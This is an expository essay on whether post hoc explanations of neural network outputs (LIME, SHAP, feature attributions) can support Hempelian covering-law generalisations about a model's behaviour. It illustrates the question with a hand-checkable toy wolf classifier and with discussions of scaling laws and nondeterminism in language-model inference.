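# Whether post hoc explanations of neural network outputs can support general laws of model behaviour

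## Networks, post hoc explanations and the question of laws

A post hoc explanation is an account of a trained machine-learning model's output that a separate method produces afterwards, without changing the model. Such methods exist because many models, especially neural networks, involve too much arithmetic for anyone to follow from input to output. A typical explanation of an image classifier's output marks the parts of a photograph that contributed to the answer, and an explanation of a medical model's output might list the symptoms that contributed.

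On a view that goes back to the 1940s, explaining an event means deriving it from particular facts and at least one general law. Philosophers call this a covering-law explanation. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) gives the example of deriving the length of a flagpole's shadow from the flagpole's height, the angle of the sun and the laws of trigonometry. A network's output can have a covering-law explanation only if some general statement about the network can serve as the law. Philosophers of science disagree about whether post hoc methods can supply such a statement.

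### What a trained network is

A neural network is a mathematical function. It takes numbers as input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear operation, such as replacing negative values with zero. The last layer produces the output, which for a classifier is usually a score for each possible answer. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write the network as f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ is the parameters, meaning the weights and any other adjustable numbers.

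A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the parameters θ. In supervised learning, which Beisbart and Räz (2022) describe in *Philosophy of science at sea* as the dominant approach, engineers collect examples and label each with the correct answer. The procedure then adjusts θ in many small steps to reduce the network's error on those examples. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) uses the example of an 18-layer network in a hospital system that learned from 41,479 mammograms to sort breast tissue into four density categories. In testing, it matched expert assessments 77 per cent of the time.

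After training, θ is fixed, so the network is one particular function that gives the same output whenever it gets the same input. (A chatbot can reply differently to the same question because the software around the network picks words at random according to the probabilities the network computes.) So if a method yields two different explanations of one output, the difference comes from the method.

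Simon and colleagues point out that researchers who have a copy of a network can record every weight and intermediate value in it, and they attribute the difficulty to complexity rather than opacity. A single prediction can involve millions of multiplications, according to *Methods Overview* (Molnar, 2025), a chapter of a textbook on interpretable machine learning. Beisbart and Räz add that even scientists who know all the parameters cannot easily match the activity of the neurons to anything they recognise in the data, such as an ear or a patch of grass.

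### The wolf example

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad image classifier in *Why Should I Trust You?*. They trained it on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

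An invented classifier on the same theme is small enough to check by hand. It receives three yes-or-no facts about a photograph, each coded as 1 or 0: whether there is snow, whether the animal has thick fur, and whether its ears are pointed. It computes

score = 0.1 + 0.6 × snow × fur + 0.2 × ears

and answers "wolf" if the score is 0.5 or above and "not wolf" if it is lower. There are eight possible inputs.

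| Snow | Thick fur | Pointed ears | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | not wolf |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | not wolf |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | not wolf |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | not wolf |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | not wolf |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | not wolf |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | wolf |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | wolf |

Only inputs with both snow and thick fur give "wolf". Because the formula multiplies snow by fur, neither has any effect without the other. Pointed ears always add 0.2 to the score but never change the answer, because the score rises either from 0.1 to 0.3 or from 0.7 to 0.9 without crossing 0.5.

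Anyone can establish these general statements by reading down the table, but this is practical only when there are few features. Thirty yes-or-no features would need more than a billion rows, and a network that classifies photographs takes in thousands of pixels, each with many possible values. A general statement about such a network has to rest on less than a complete inspection.

### Features, attributions and surrogates

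A feature is a property of an input that can be used in an explanation, such as a word in a text, a region of an image, a column in a table or, in the wolf example, snow. It need not be a quantity the model computes with. Ribeiro and colleagues note that a text classifier may represent words as long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a reader, while the explanation uses only the presence or absence of given words.

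A feature attribution gives each feature a number for its contribution to one output. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts flu for a patient, where sneezing and headache count towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue counts against it. In the wolf example, suppose a photograph has all three features and a score of 0.9. One natural attribution starts from 0.1, assigns 0.2 to the ears and splits the remaining 0.6 equally between snow and fur. But the equal split is a convention. Removing either the snow or the fur alone lowers the score by 0.6, so one could just as well assign 0.6 to each and accept that the contributions no longer add up to the score. Attribution methods differ in such choices, so two methods can give different attributions for the same output without either containing an arithmetic error.

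An attribution of this kind is a local explanation, because it concerns one output. A global explanation concerns the model's behaviour over all inputs or a wide class of them. Erasmus and colleagues give the toy example of a network that has learned to output the absolute value of a number. The explanation "the output equals the input" is correct for 1 and every other positive number, but it fails for −1. A global explanation would have to cover the negative numbers too.

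Global methods, as Molnar describes them, report a model's average behaviour across a dataset. A global explanation therefore does not necessarily describe what the model does on each input. In the wolf table, adding snow raises the score by 0.3 on average, but not by that amount for any individual photograph, because the rise is 0.6 where there is thick fur and zero where there is none.

A surrogate model is a simple model that imitates a complex one, either near one input or across all inputs. The rule "wolf if there is snow" is a crude surrogate for the wolf classifier and gives the same answer on six of the eight inputs. The linear formula −0.05 + 0.3 × snow + 0.3 × fur + 0.2 × ears, with the same threshold of 0.5, gives the same answer on all eight, but each of its scores differs from the classifier's by exactly 0.15.

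An explanation is faithful to the extent that it correctly describes what the model does. The linear formula is perfectly faithful to the wolf classifier's answers but not to its scores, and it leaves out that snow and fur work only in combination. Anyone who calls an explanation faithful should therefore say which aspect of the model it is faithful to, and over which inputs. The inputs matter because, as Ribeiro and colleagues note, a feature can be very important near one input and matter very little overall, or the reverse. An explanation can also be faithful when the model's answer is wrong, as when a classifier mistakes a husky for a wolf because of the snow and the explanation names the snow.

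Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). It makes randomly altered copies of one input, obtains the model's output for each, and fits a linear surrogate to these outputs, giving the most weight to the copies nearest the original. The surrogate's coefficients are the feature attribution.

### What a law could be about

The phrase "a law about neural networks" is ambiguous, which causes trouble in this debate. It can refer to a law about one trained model. The statement "This classifier outputs 'wolf' whenever a photograph has snow and thick fur" is general because it covers photographs nobody has taken yet, but it describes only one fixed function. It would still be true of that classifier if it failed for a newly trained one.

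A law can also cover a whole class of models or training runs. Simon and colleagues collect such regularities and compare them with the laws of Kepler, Boyle and Hooke. Their examples include neural scaling laws, which relate a network's performance to quantities such as its size and the amount of training data. These laws mostly describe coarse statistics. They can help predict the size of a network's error, but they don't explain why a network labelled a particular photograph "wolf".

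A law that holds for one model may not hold for similar models. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) defines "decision-basis multiplicity" as two models of comparable accuracy giving the same answer for the same input but relying on different features. The study looks for this by comparing the top-ranked features in post hoc attributions for pairs of models, so part of any difference it finds could come from the attributions rather than the models. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), which concerns another widely used attribution method, separates three possible sources of difference: comparable models may behave differently on the same case, different methods may disagree about one model, and a single method may give a new result when rerun on the same query.

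Finally, a law might be about the world that the training data came from, for instance that wolves tend to live where it snows. Scientists who train a network on their data often hope to learn something of this kind. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, calls this aim "phenomenon understanding" and distinguishes it from "model understanding". Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, similarly distinguishes the cause of a model's prediction from the causes of a real-world phenomenon. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that explaining a model does not by itself explain the phenomenon. Reliability tests compare a model's predictions with what happens, and faithfulness tests compare an explanation with the model. Even perfect scores on both would not show that the model reaches its results in the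 way the phenomenon produces them.

The argument is convincing, and the wolf case supports it. Suppose every wolf ever photographed stood in snow and no other photographed animal did. A classifier that relied only on snow would then never err, and an explanation that named snow would be wholly faithful, but snow still would not make an animal a wolf. By the same separation, a law about the model, such as "this classifier relies on snow", can be true even though snow has nothing to do with being a wolf.

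### The question

The question is whether post hoc explanations of a single trained network's outputs can support general laws about that network's behaviour.

People who rely on an explanation of one output usually want to know what the model will do next time. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, give the example of a doctor who reads the contributions of a patient's features as a guide to what would follow if one of those features changed. The changed patient is a new input, so the doctor is making a claim about a case that the explanation did not cover. Günther and colleagues accept that local explanations can be useful rules of thumb for exploring data or debugging code, where an occasional wrong conclusion may do little harm, but they worry about high-risk uses.

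People made this step in the husky experiment. Ribeiro and colleagues showed ten of the bad classifier's predictions, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course, and asked how the classifier told the animals apart. Twelve students mentioned snow. After seeing LIME explanations of the same ten predictions, 25 did, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from ten to three. The students had correctly inferred how the classifier works in general from a handful of explained outputs. But the classifier's behaviour on the 60 further photographs is better evidence for that conclusion, and someone who has only the explanations lacks it.

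Erasmus and colleagues hold that covering-law explanation applies to the outputs of neural networks as it does to any other scientific phenomenon, however complex the network. Páez replies that it does not, partly because LIME's results for one image do not carry over to similar images and can change when the sampling is repeated. Páez argues that nobody can therefore identify the features a true law would have to include.

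## What makes a generalisation a law

Judging this dispute requires a standard for what counts as a law. The philosopher Carl Hempel supplied the usual one and described two forms of covering-law explanation. Later philosophers found parts of his standard too strict, and some would accept generalisations that have exceptions or hold only within limits.

### Explaining with exact laws

*Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) starts with the example of a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly and then rises fast. The heat reaches the glass tube first, so the tube expands and leaves more room for the mercury. The heat then reaches the mercury, which expands considerably more than glass. This explanation combines particular facts (the thermometer is a glass tube partly full of mercury, and it is in hot water) with general laws about how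 much glass and mercury expand and how poorly glass conducts heat. Together, the facts and laws entail that the mercury will first drop and then rise.

The general pattern is the deductive-nomological (DN) form, from the Greek *nomos*, "law":

laws L₁, …, Lᵣ + particular facts C₁, …, Cₖ ⟹ E

The explanandum, E, is a sentence that describes the event to be explained, and the explanans consists of the laws and facts. Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for an explanation. E must follow logically from the explanans. The explanans must contain general laws, and the derivation must depend on them. The explanans must be testable by observation or experiment, at least in principle. Every sentence in the explanans must be true, a requirement called factivity.

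Hempel and Oppenheim considered requiring that an explanation be strongly supported by evidence rather than true. Under that rule, an explanation could be correct in one decade and incorrect in the next, when new evidence came in. They thought it more natural to say that such an explanation had never been correct, though it had seemed so.

Anyone who had known the laws and facts in a DN explanation beforehand could have deduced that the event would happen. "The car turned over because a tyre blew out at high speed" does not meet this standard, because nobody could have predicted the accident from that information alone.

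### Explaining with statistical laws

Many useful laws give only a probability. Hempel (1968), in *Maximal Specificity and Lawlikeness in Probabilistic Explanation*, treats them with a second form, the inductive-statistical (IS) one:

p(P | Q) = r, and this case is Q; so, with support r, this case is P

Here p(P | Q) is the probability that something with property Q also has property P. If 95 per cent of people with a streptococcal infection recover quickly after taking penicillin, and Jones had the infection and took penicillin, then Jones's quick recovery was to be expected. The premises don't entail the recovery, but they support it strongly. Hempel requires r to be close to 1 but sets no minimum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* points out that a law that gave recovery a probability below one half could not explain it in this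 way, even if Jones did recover.

True statistical premises can support opposite conclusions about the same case. Suppose that 90 per cent of people infected with the malaria parasite fall ill, and that 95 per cent of people with one copy of the sickle-cell gene do not. Jones is infected and has one copy of the gene. Hempel observes that one argument now supports the conclusion that Jones will fall ill and another that he won't, so we can seem to explain either outcome. Exact laws can't produce this conflict, because true premises never entail both a statement and its negation.

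The problem comes from the choice of reference class, the group Q over which the law's probability is calculated. Hempel requires the probability to be the same in every narrower class to which, as far as anyone knows, the case belongs. (The rule exempts trivial classes, such as infected people who fall ill.) If 95 per cent of infected people with the gene stay well, the gene explains why Jones stayed healthy. The law about infected people in general cannot explain his case, because the probability is different for those with the gene.

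The wolf example has the same structure. Among photographs with snow, the classifier answers "wolf" exactly when there is thick fur, so

p(wolf | snow) = p(fur | snow)

Suppose a classifier answers "wolf" to a snowy photograph only when it also shows thick fur, as 90 of every 100 snowy photographs in a collection do. The statistical law "90 per cent of photographs with snow get the answer 'wolf'" is then true of that collection. But it would lead one to expect "wolf" with probability 0.9 for a snowy photograph of a short-haired dog, which the classifier always labels "not wolf". The right reference class specifies whether a snowy photograph shows thick fur. The 90 per cent is also partly a fact about the collection. Since the trained network is a fixed function, any probability strictly between 0 and 1 in a law about its outputs comes from features that the law leaves out and from how often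 they occur.

### What separates a law from a list

Both forms need laws, and Hempel and Oppenheim found it much harder to define a law than to set out the forms. A law must be true. In the 1770s Bode proposed a formula for the distances of the planets from the sun. It fitted the evidence of the time, but it did not fit Neptune, which was discovered later. On their view the formula had never been a law, even though it was once reasonable to think it was. They call a sentence "lawlike" if it has every characteristic of a law except possibly truth.

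A law must also be general, and a statement can be universal in form without being general in this sense. Suppose a basket contains only red apples. "Every apple in this basket is red" is true and has universal form, but it does not explain why a particular apple in the basket is red, because it only summarises the colours of a few apples. Hempel argues that "all F are G" has no explanatory force if it means only "a is G, b is G and c is G".

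A statement can be lawlike even if it covers only finitely many things. There have presumably been, and will be, only finitely many robins' eggs, yet "All robins' eggs are greenish-blue" is lawlike because its wording, unlike that of the apple sentence, does not restrict it to a fixed set of objects. In a more extreme example from Hempel, Newton's law of gravitation implies a law about the attraction between two solid copper spheres weighing ten and a hundred tonnes. Possibly no such pair has ever existed, but the law still gives the force that would act between them if someone made one.

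Hempel and Oppenheim also require that fundamental laws mention no particular object, which excludes generalisations about a single classifier. But they allow for derivative laws, which follow from more general ones and may mention particular objects. Galileo's law of free fall near the earth's surface, for example, follows from Newton's laws together with the earth's mass and radius. A general statement about one trained network follows from arithmetic together with the values of the network's parameters, so it seems to have much the same status as Galileo's law. It is less like the generalisation about the apples, because the parameters determine the output even for photographs that nobody has taken, while facts about the basket determine nothing about an apple that was never in it.

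### Predicates that carry over to new cases

A generalisation that goes beyond listing observed cases can fit every observation and still be wrong. Nelson Goodman showed this with the invented word "grue". An object is grue if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so the observations fit both "All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue". Yet the two generalisations imply different colours for every emerald not examined before then. Goodman used "projectible" for predicates, such as "green", that people can rightly extend from observed cases to new ones.

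Statistical laws have the same problem. In 1968, Hempel defined a "fleagaroo jump" as a jump that was either made by a flea and examined before 2000, or made by a kangaroo and not examined before 2000. Biologists could measure any number of short flea jumps before 2000 and still have no reason to expect 90 per cent of all fleagaroo jumps to be short.

Goodman's own answer was that "green" is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many more past predictions. But past use does not explain why people were right to rely on a word, and it is a doubtful guide to neural networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that networks often solve problems with concepts that are not obvious to people. Ribeiro and colleagues' husky classifier responded to snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture.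 If every light background in a set of photographs happens to be snow, then "snow" and "light background" fit its answers equally well. "Snow" is the more natural word for describing wolves, but it would give the wrong prediction of the classifier's answer for a husky on pale sand. Both predicates are ordinary words, and the way to choose between them is to test the classifier on photographs that only one of them describes.

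### Laws and counterfactuals

Laws also differ from accidental truths in supporting counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened in cases that never occurred. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Hempel's examples. Even if everyone on a certain school board in 1964 was bald, that gives no reason to think that someone else would have been bald if they had joined. But "All gases expand when heated under constant pressure" does support the claim that an unheated sample would have expanded if someone had heated it.

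Explanations of single outputs often rest on generalisations. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, considers someone who receives one decision from a model and asks why the model did not give the other. Räz reads this as a question about the general properties of the function that separates the two answers. A person who just wants to know which small changes would have reversed the decision needs to know only how the function behaves near that one input.

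Counterfactuals about a gas that nobody heated are hard to check directly, but counterfactuals about a network are easier because researchers can change the input and run the network again. Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress that experiments on networks are perfectly reproducible and that researchers can alter any part of the computation as precisely as they like. Choosing the right change is still difficult. For example, removing the snow from a photograph means putting something in its place, and a white studio floor might leave the network's answer unchanged while grass might reverse it.

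Hempel examined several proposals for distinguishing laws from accidental generalisations and rejected them all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no later account has won general acceptance. One obstacle is circularity. Laws support counterfactuals, but philosophers who define laws by that fact must explain what makes a counterfactual true without appealing to laws.

### Laws with exceptions, and invariance

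Much of science does not depend on exceptionless laws. Mendel's law of segregation gives each of the two forms of a gene a probability of 0.5 of ending up in a given reproductive cell. Biologists use it widely, though they know that some genes break it by getting into more than half of these cells. Economists likewise rely on the principle that preferences are transitive, so that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two responses to such cases. Sandra Mitchell counts generalisations like Mendel's as laws and adjusts the criteria. James Woodward denies that they are laws but holds that they still explain, which would mean that explanations do not need laws.

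People often defend calling a generalisation a law by adding "other things being equal". The clause has content only if someone can say which things must be equal. "Other things being equal, snow makes the classifier answer 'wolf'" is true if the unstated condition is thick fur and false if it is short fur. Stating the condition gives an exact law about snow and thick fur, but leaving it open allows any failure to be excused afterwards.

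Woodward replaces universality with invariance. A generalisation is invariant if it still holds, within some range, when someone intervenes to change its variables. An intervention changes one variable without affecting the outcome by any other route. To explain why a variable Y has the value y, one states that X has the value x and gives a generalisation relating changes in X to changes in Y. The generalisation must be at least approximately true and must give y for x. It must also correctly give a different value of Y for at least one other value to which someone could set X. A generalisation that fails outside its range can still explain what happens inside it.

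Woodward's demand is looser than Hempel's in one respect and stricter in another. "Photographs with snow and thick fur get the answer 'wolf'" is an exact law, and with the right particular facts it yields a deductive-nomological explanation. But it covers only photographs that have snow, so we can't use it to work out what happens if the snow is removed. To satisfy Woodward, we have to add that all other photographs get "not wolf", which turns a sufficient condition into a statement of how the answer depends on the features.

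### Deeper and shallower generalisations

The philosopher Buijsman, whom Räz cites on this approach, applies Woodward's account to AI. In Buijsman's version, an explanation of an output must contain a generalisation that is accurate, within a chosen margin, for both the actual input and at least one input with a different output. A feature attribution alone does not qualify, because it shows which features mattered but not how the output depends on them. Buijsman still considers attributions useful for finding faults.

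Among generalisations that qualify, Buijsman counts an explanation as deeper if its generalisation is broader, more abstract and more accurate. For example, "High cholesterol causes heart disease" is less accurate than the same claim about low-density cholesterol if only the low-density kind causes the disease.

Abstractness concerns the choice of variables. Suppose someone trains a pigeon to peck at anything red and then shows it a scarlet card. "It pecked because the card was red" is a better explanation than "because the card was scarlet", since it also correctly predicts that the pigeon would peck at a crimson card. But a variable can be too abstract. "It pecked because of something stimulating", where the stimulus could be a red object, food or a tickle on the chin, covers still more cases but includes causes irrelevant to the card. Buijsman therefore prefers the most abstract variable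 that excludes such irrelevant causes. For an image classifier, "mostly yellow" usually explains more than a list of yellow pixels.

A generalisation can also cover more than one model. Some image classifiers recognise the tench, a freshwater fish, by human fingers, because anglers tend to hold the fish up in photographs. One explanation is that fingers went with the label in the training data, so relying on them was an easy way to reduce error. The same explanation would apply to many other networks that rely on similar cues. Buijsman concedes that these other models must be relevant and leaves open how to define relevance.

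That breadth helps explain why a network acquired a habit, but it is much less useful for deriving the network's answer to the next photograph, which requires breadth over the inputs of this one model. The proposal also has no rule for weighing its three standards against each other. Buijsman suggests that a small decision tree, a branching set of yes-or-no questions, might explain more than a larger and slightly more accurate one, but how much accuracy to give up remains a matter of judgement.

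### Laws as one virtue among several

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, treat lawfulness as a merit that an explanation may have or lack. Their framework is for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain neural networks through the causal workings of their internal parts. It draws on four philosophical perspectives, including a nomological one. They call an explanation nomological if it appeals to general laws or universal principles about neural networks. They take this idea from the deductive-nomological (DN) form but do not require explanations to follow it exactly.

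They then rate four methods for this virtue. Three get the lowest mark: sorting a network's inputs or internal activity into clusters, breaking its activity into simpler components with an auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder, and tracing the circuit of parts that performs a task. Compact proofs, which turn an explanation into a mathematical guarantee about a model's accuracy, get the middle mark. A complete record of the network's computation on one input is accurate and causal, and amounts to a formal proof that the network gives a particular output for that input. Even so, it fails because it contains no general principle.

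Ayonrinde and Jaburi based the ratings on their own judgement, using a written rubric that requires principles about neural networks in general. A true law about one wolf classifier would not qualify. The low ratings are therefore evidence that the field has few laws covering many networks, but they leave open whether a single network has laws of its own. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want researchers to look for laws that cover many networks. They compare cataloguing a model's features to naming every beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the species evolved or interact.

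### Five tests

In the absence of an agreed definition, one can put five questions to any proposed law about a model:

- Scope: which inputs, and which models, does the statement cover?
- Accuracy: in what share of those cases is it true?
- Going beyond the observed cases: does it apply to cases nobody has examined, in terms that there is reason to project?
- Support for counterfactuals: does it correctly imply what would have happened if the input, or something else it mentions, had been different?
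- Stability: does it go on holding when conditions change, for instance when the mix of photographs shifts or engineers retrain the model?

Four statements show how the answers can differ. The first two are about the wolf classifier, on the assumption that every snowy photograph in its test set happened to show an animal with thick fur.

| Statement | Scope | Accuracy | Beyond observed cases | Counterfactuals | Stability |
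|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier labelled every test photo with snow "wolf" | The test photos | Exact | No | No | None as a guide to new photos |
| The classifier labels photos with snow and fur "wolf" | All such photos, one model | Exact | Yes | Partly | Until retraining |
| The output is the highest-scoring class | All inputs, all classifiers of this design | Exact | Yes | Yes, about scores | Survives retraining |
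| Loss falls as a power of training compute | Many models | Approximate | Yes | Yes, about overall error | Within a range |

The statement about the test photographs is like Hempel and Oppenheim's example about the apples in a basket. It is true and will remain so as a record of those photographs, but extending it to all snowy photographs would make it wrong about every one that shows a short-haired dog.

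The generalisation "The classifier labels photos with snow and fur 'wolf'" does much better. It covers new photographs, and it correctly implies that a furry animal on grass would have been labelled "wolf" if there had been snow. It also holds whatever the ears look like and however often snow and fur occur together. It supports counterfactuals only partially because, as Woodward's test showed, it doesn't imply what label a photograph would get if the snow were removed. It might not hold after retraining, but that is no objection to a law about one fixed function.

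The statement "the output is the highest-scoring class" passes all five tests. It applies to the wolf classifier if "not wolf" scores 1 minus the score for "wolf". Combined with the fact that "wolf" scored highest, it gives a valid DN explanation of the output. But engineers built the classifier to work this way, so the law is not a discovery. It is also nearly useless to someone who asks why this photograph was classified as "wolf", because it leaves open why "wolf" scored highest and doesn't mention snow or fur.

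The power law belongs with the scaling laws that Simon and colleagues collect. In its simplest form it is

loss = a × C⁻ᵇ

where loss is the measure of error that training reduces, C is training compute (the amount of calculation spent on training), and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from models they have already trained. If b were 0.05, doubling the compute would cut the loss by about 3.4 per cent. The law applies to models that nobody has trained yet, and it supports the counterfactual that a given model would have had a lower loss with more compute. It holds only approximately, and a change in the design of the network or in its training data can change the constants, so it fits Woodward's notion of invariance better than Hempel's notion of a law. As a law about average error, it leaves open the answer to any single photograph.

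## The dispute over covering-law explanations of networks

Scaling laws do not explain why a network gave a particular answer, but Erasmus and colleagues hold that individual answers already have covering-law explanations. They apply four philosophical accounts of explanation to networks. Only two of these, the deductive-nomological (DN) and inductive-statistical (IS) accounts, require a general law. The other two explain an event by describing the causal processes or the mechanism that produced it. Páez rejects all four applications.

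### The indefeasibility thesis

Erasmus and colleagues defend an "indefeasibility thesis", which holds that adding complexity to the explanation of a phenomenon does not make the phenomenon any less explainable. They reject the common assumption that networks become less explainable as they gain the complexity needed for accuracy on hard tasks.

In a DN explanation, a law L and some facts entail the explanandum x. If L is replaced with several more detailed laws that together entail it, the new premises still entail x, so they still give a DN explanation, however many there are. Erasmus and colleagues use the example of a steel bearing that moves across a table when someone brings a magnet near it. The explanation could use the law "Magnetic fields attract ferrous metals", or it could use detailed laws of magnetic force and motion, along with the distance to the magnet and the friction of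 the table. The longer version is still a deduction from laws, though most people would find it less appealing.

The thesis is less secure for IS explanations, because a new premise can change the probability. Erasmus and colleagues accept this and reply that the explanation may become less successful but still be an explanation. But they also hold that if a mutated BRCA1 gene gave a lower probability of breast cancer, the mutation could not explain a patient's cancer. By that standard, extra information can destroy an IS explanation. For example, if Hempel's malaria patient fell ill, the law about infected people in general would seem to explain his illness until we learned that he had the sickle-cell gene.

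Erasmus and colleagues agree that complexity can make an explanation harder to understand. They argue that understanding depends partly on the person, whereas a deduction is valid whether or not anyone can follow it. They define interpretation as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. On this view, a network's output is explainable before anyone applies a post hoc method to it.

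### Deducing an output from the weights

Their main example is the hospital system that sorts mammograms by breast density. The first 17 of its 18 layers are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small sets of weights across the whole image. The last layer combines the results into a number for each density category, and the system normally assigns the image to the most probable category.

To explain why the system put an image in a category, Erasmus and colleagues would list every weight and every connection between the nodes. These serve as the lawlike premises, along with the rule that the most probable category wins. The particular facts are the numbers that encode the image. A corresponding explanation for the wolf classifier fits in a few lines:

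- Law: for every photograph, score = 0.1 + 0.6 × snow × fur + 0.2 × ears.
- Law: the classifier answers "wolf" whenever the score is 0.5 or above.
- Fact: this photograph has snow = 1, fur = 1 and ears = 0.
- Conclusion: the score is 0.7, so the classifier answers "wolf".

Erasmus and colleagues also include the output value among the particular facts. If this value were the category itself, the derivation would be trivial, because its conclusion would be one of its premises. But they don't need to include it, because the weights, the rule and the image already entail the category.

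This explanation takes its laws from the network's stored parameters and uses no post hoc method. For a real image classifier, its premises would mention pixels and weights rather than snow. If the explanation succeeds, it shows that there are laws about a single network for a post hoc method to find or at least approximate, but it does not show that LIME can supply one.

Páez argues that the claim that networks are explainable is either trivial, if an "explanation" is whatever produced the output, known or unknown, or false, if it is a true description that somebody can give. Erasmus and colleagues also mean a description that somebody gives, so he and they disagree about whether anyone can give a true one that contains laws.

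### Wrong outputs and variable outputs

Páez first objects that no class of inputs produces the correct decision every time, and that repeating the sampling can sometimes produce a different decision. Páez concludes that no deterministic laws can link a network's inputs to its outputs. But Páez conflates wrong outputs with outputs that vary when the input stays the same, and only variation would count against a deterministic law.

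Holmberg (2022), in *Towards Benchmarking Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, gives a clear example of an error that follows a rule. Holmberg showed people pictures of animals together with the answers of ResNet50, a standard image classifier. Its training data had no category for horses, and it labelled a horse "great dane". "This classifier never answers 'horse'" is therefore an exact law that covers every possible picture and guarantees a wrong answer for every picture of a horse.

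For the claim that decisions vary, Páez cites two sources, and both concern explanations. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and then built a second one for images in which every pixel value was lower by 1. They adjusted the second network to cancel the shift. If a unit in the first layer computes w·x + b, where w is its weights and b its bias (a constant that it adds), then for inputs shifted by m the new bias is b − w·m, and

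w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b

The two networks therefore gave the same output for every pair of corresponding images, and both had an accuracy of 98.3 per cent. Several attribution methods nevertheless produced different explanations for them. In the other source, the textbook chapter *LIME*, Molnar warns that repeating the sampling can change the explanation but not the model's decision. When Páez discusses statistical explanation later in his chapter, he also assumes that a trained model does not behave randomly.

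### When language models vary

Language models can give different replies to the same prompt, usually because the software around the network samples each token (a word or part of a word) at random from the network's probabilities. The replies therefore follow a statistical law, even though the probabilities follow an exact one. Users can often turn the randomness off by setting a quantity called the temperature to 0, which makes the software always pick the most probable token.

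A large language model can give different replies to the same prompt even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which the company sent a model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

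The cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so the order of addition can affect a sum. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Servers handle several users' requests together in a batch, and *LLM-42* (2026) describes how the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Users cannot predict the batch size, because it depends on how many other people are using the server. When Thinking Machines changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 texts were identical.

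Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how often batching changes a language model's highest-scoring token at a single step. They ran a small model on 32,640 steps in 16-bit arithmetic, both one text at a time and in batches of 32. The highest-scoring token differed at 62 steps, or 0.19 per cent. When they repeated the run without batching, nothing changed. All 62 changes happened where the scores of the top two tokens differed by less than 0.05. They found no changes in 32-bit arithmetic, which is more precise.

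Small differences can grow over a long answer, since each token affects the ones after it. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, tested models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. For one model that writes long chains of reasoning, accuracy on a mathematics test had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. The standard deviation on that test was zero in 32-bit arithmetic, although small differences remained on some other tests.

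An exact law about such a system therefore has to include conditions beyond the text the user typed. It can specify the precision, the hardware and the batch, or it can cover only inputs for which the leading score is well ahead. The wolf classifier needs no such condition because its scores are always at least 0.2 away from the threshold of 0.5, so a tiny rounding error could not change any of its answers.

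### Whether anyone can know the parameters

Páez also argues that nobody can check the values of the weights, so nobody can know that the DN explanation is true. The argument relies on a textbook definition by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, who call a model "identifiable" if a large enough training set can rule out all but one setting of its parameters. Neural networks often aren't identifiable. Suppose one internal unit of a network responds to snow and another to fur. If we swap the two units along with all their connections, the list of parameters changes but every output stays the same, so we couldn't work out which list the network has from any amount of data about its inputs and outputs.

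This limits what we can infer from data, but the engineers do not have to infer the parameters, because they have the file of parameters that the computer uses to produce the output. The layers between input and output are called "hidden" only because their values are neither inputs nor outputs. Besides, if two parameter settings give the same output for every input, exactly the same laws about outputs are true of both.

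Páez adds that training could have ended in many other parameter settings with similar accuracy. Such networks can behave quite differently. Two classifiers that are each right 90 per cent of the time may misclassify different photographs, and running both on those photographs would then tell them apart. It is also clear which network the engineers saved, even though training could have produced others.

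The objection has more force for outsiders. Someone who can use a network only through a company's website cannot read its weights and may not know when the company replaces it, so they cannot check a DN explanation based on the weights. But Hempel and Oppenheim require the premises to be true and testable in principle, and the company's engineers can test them.

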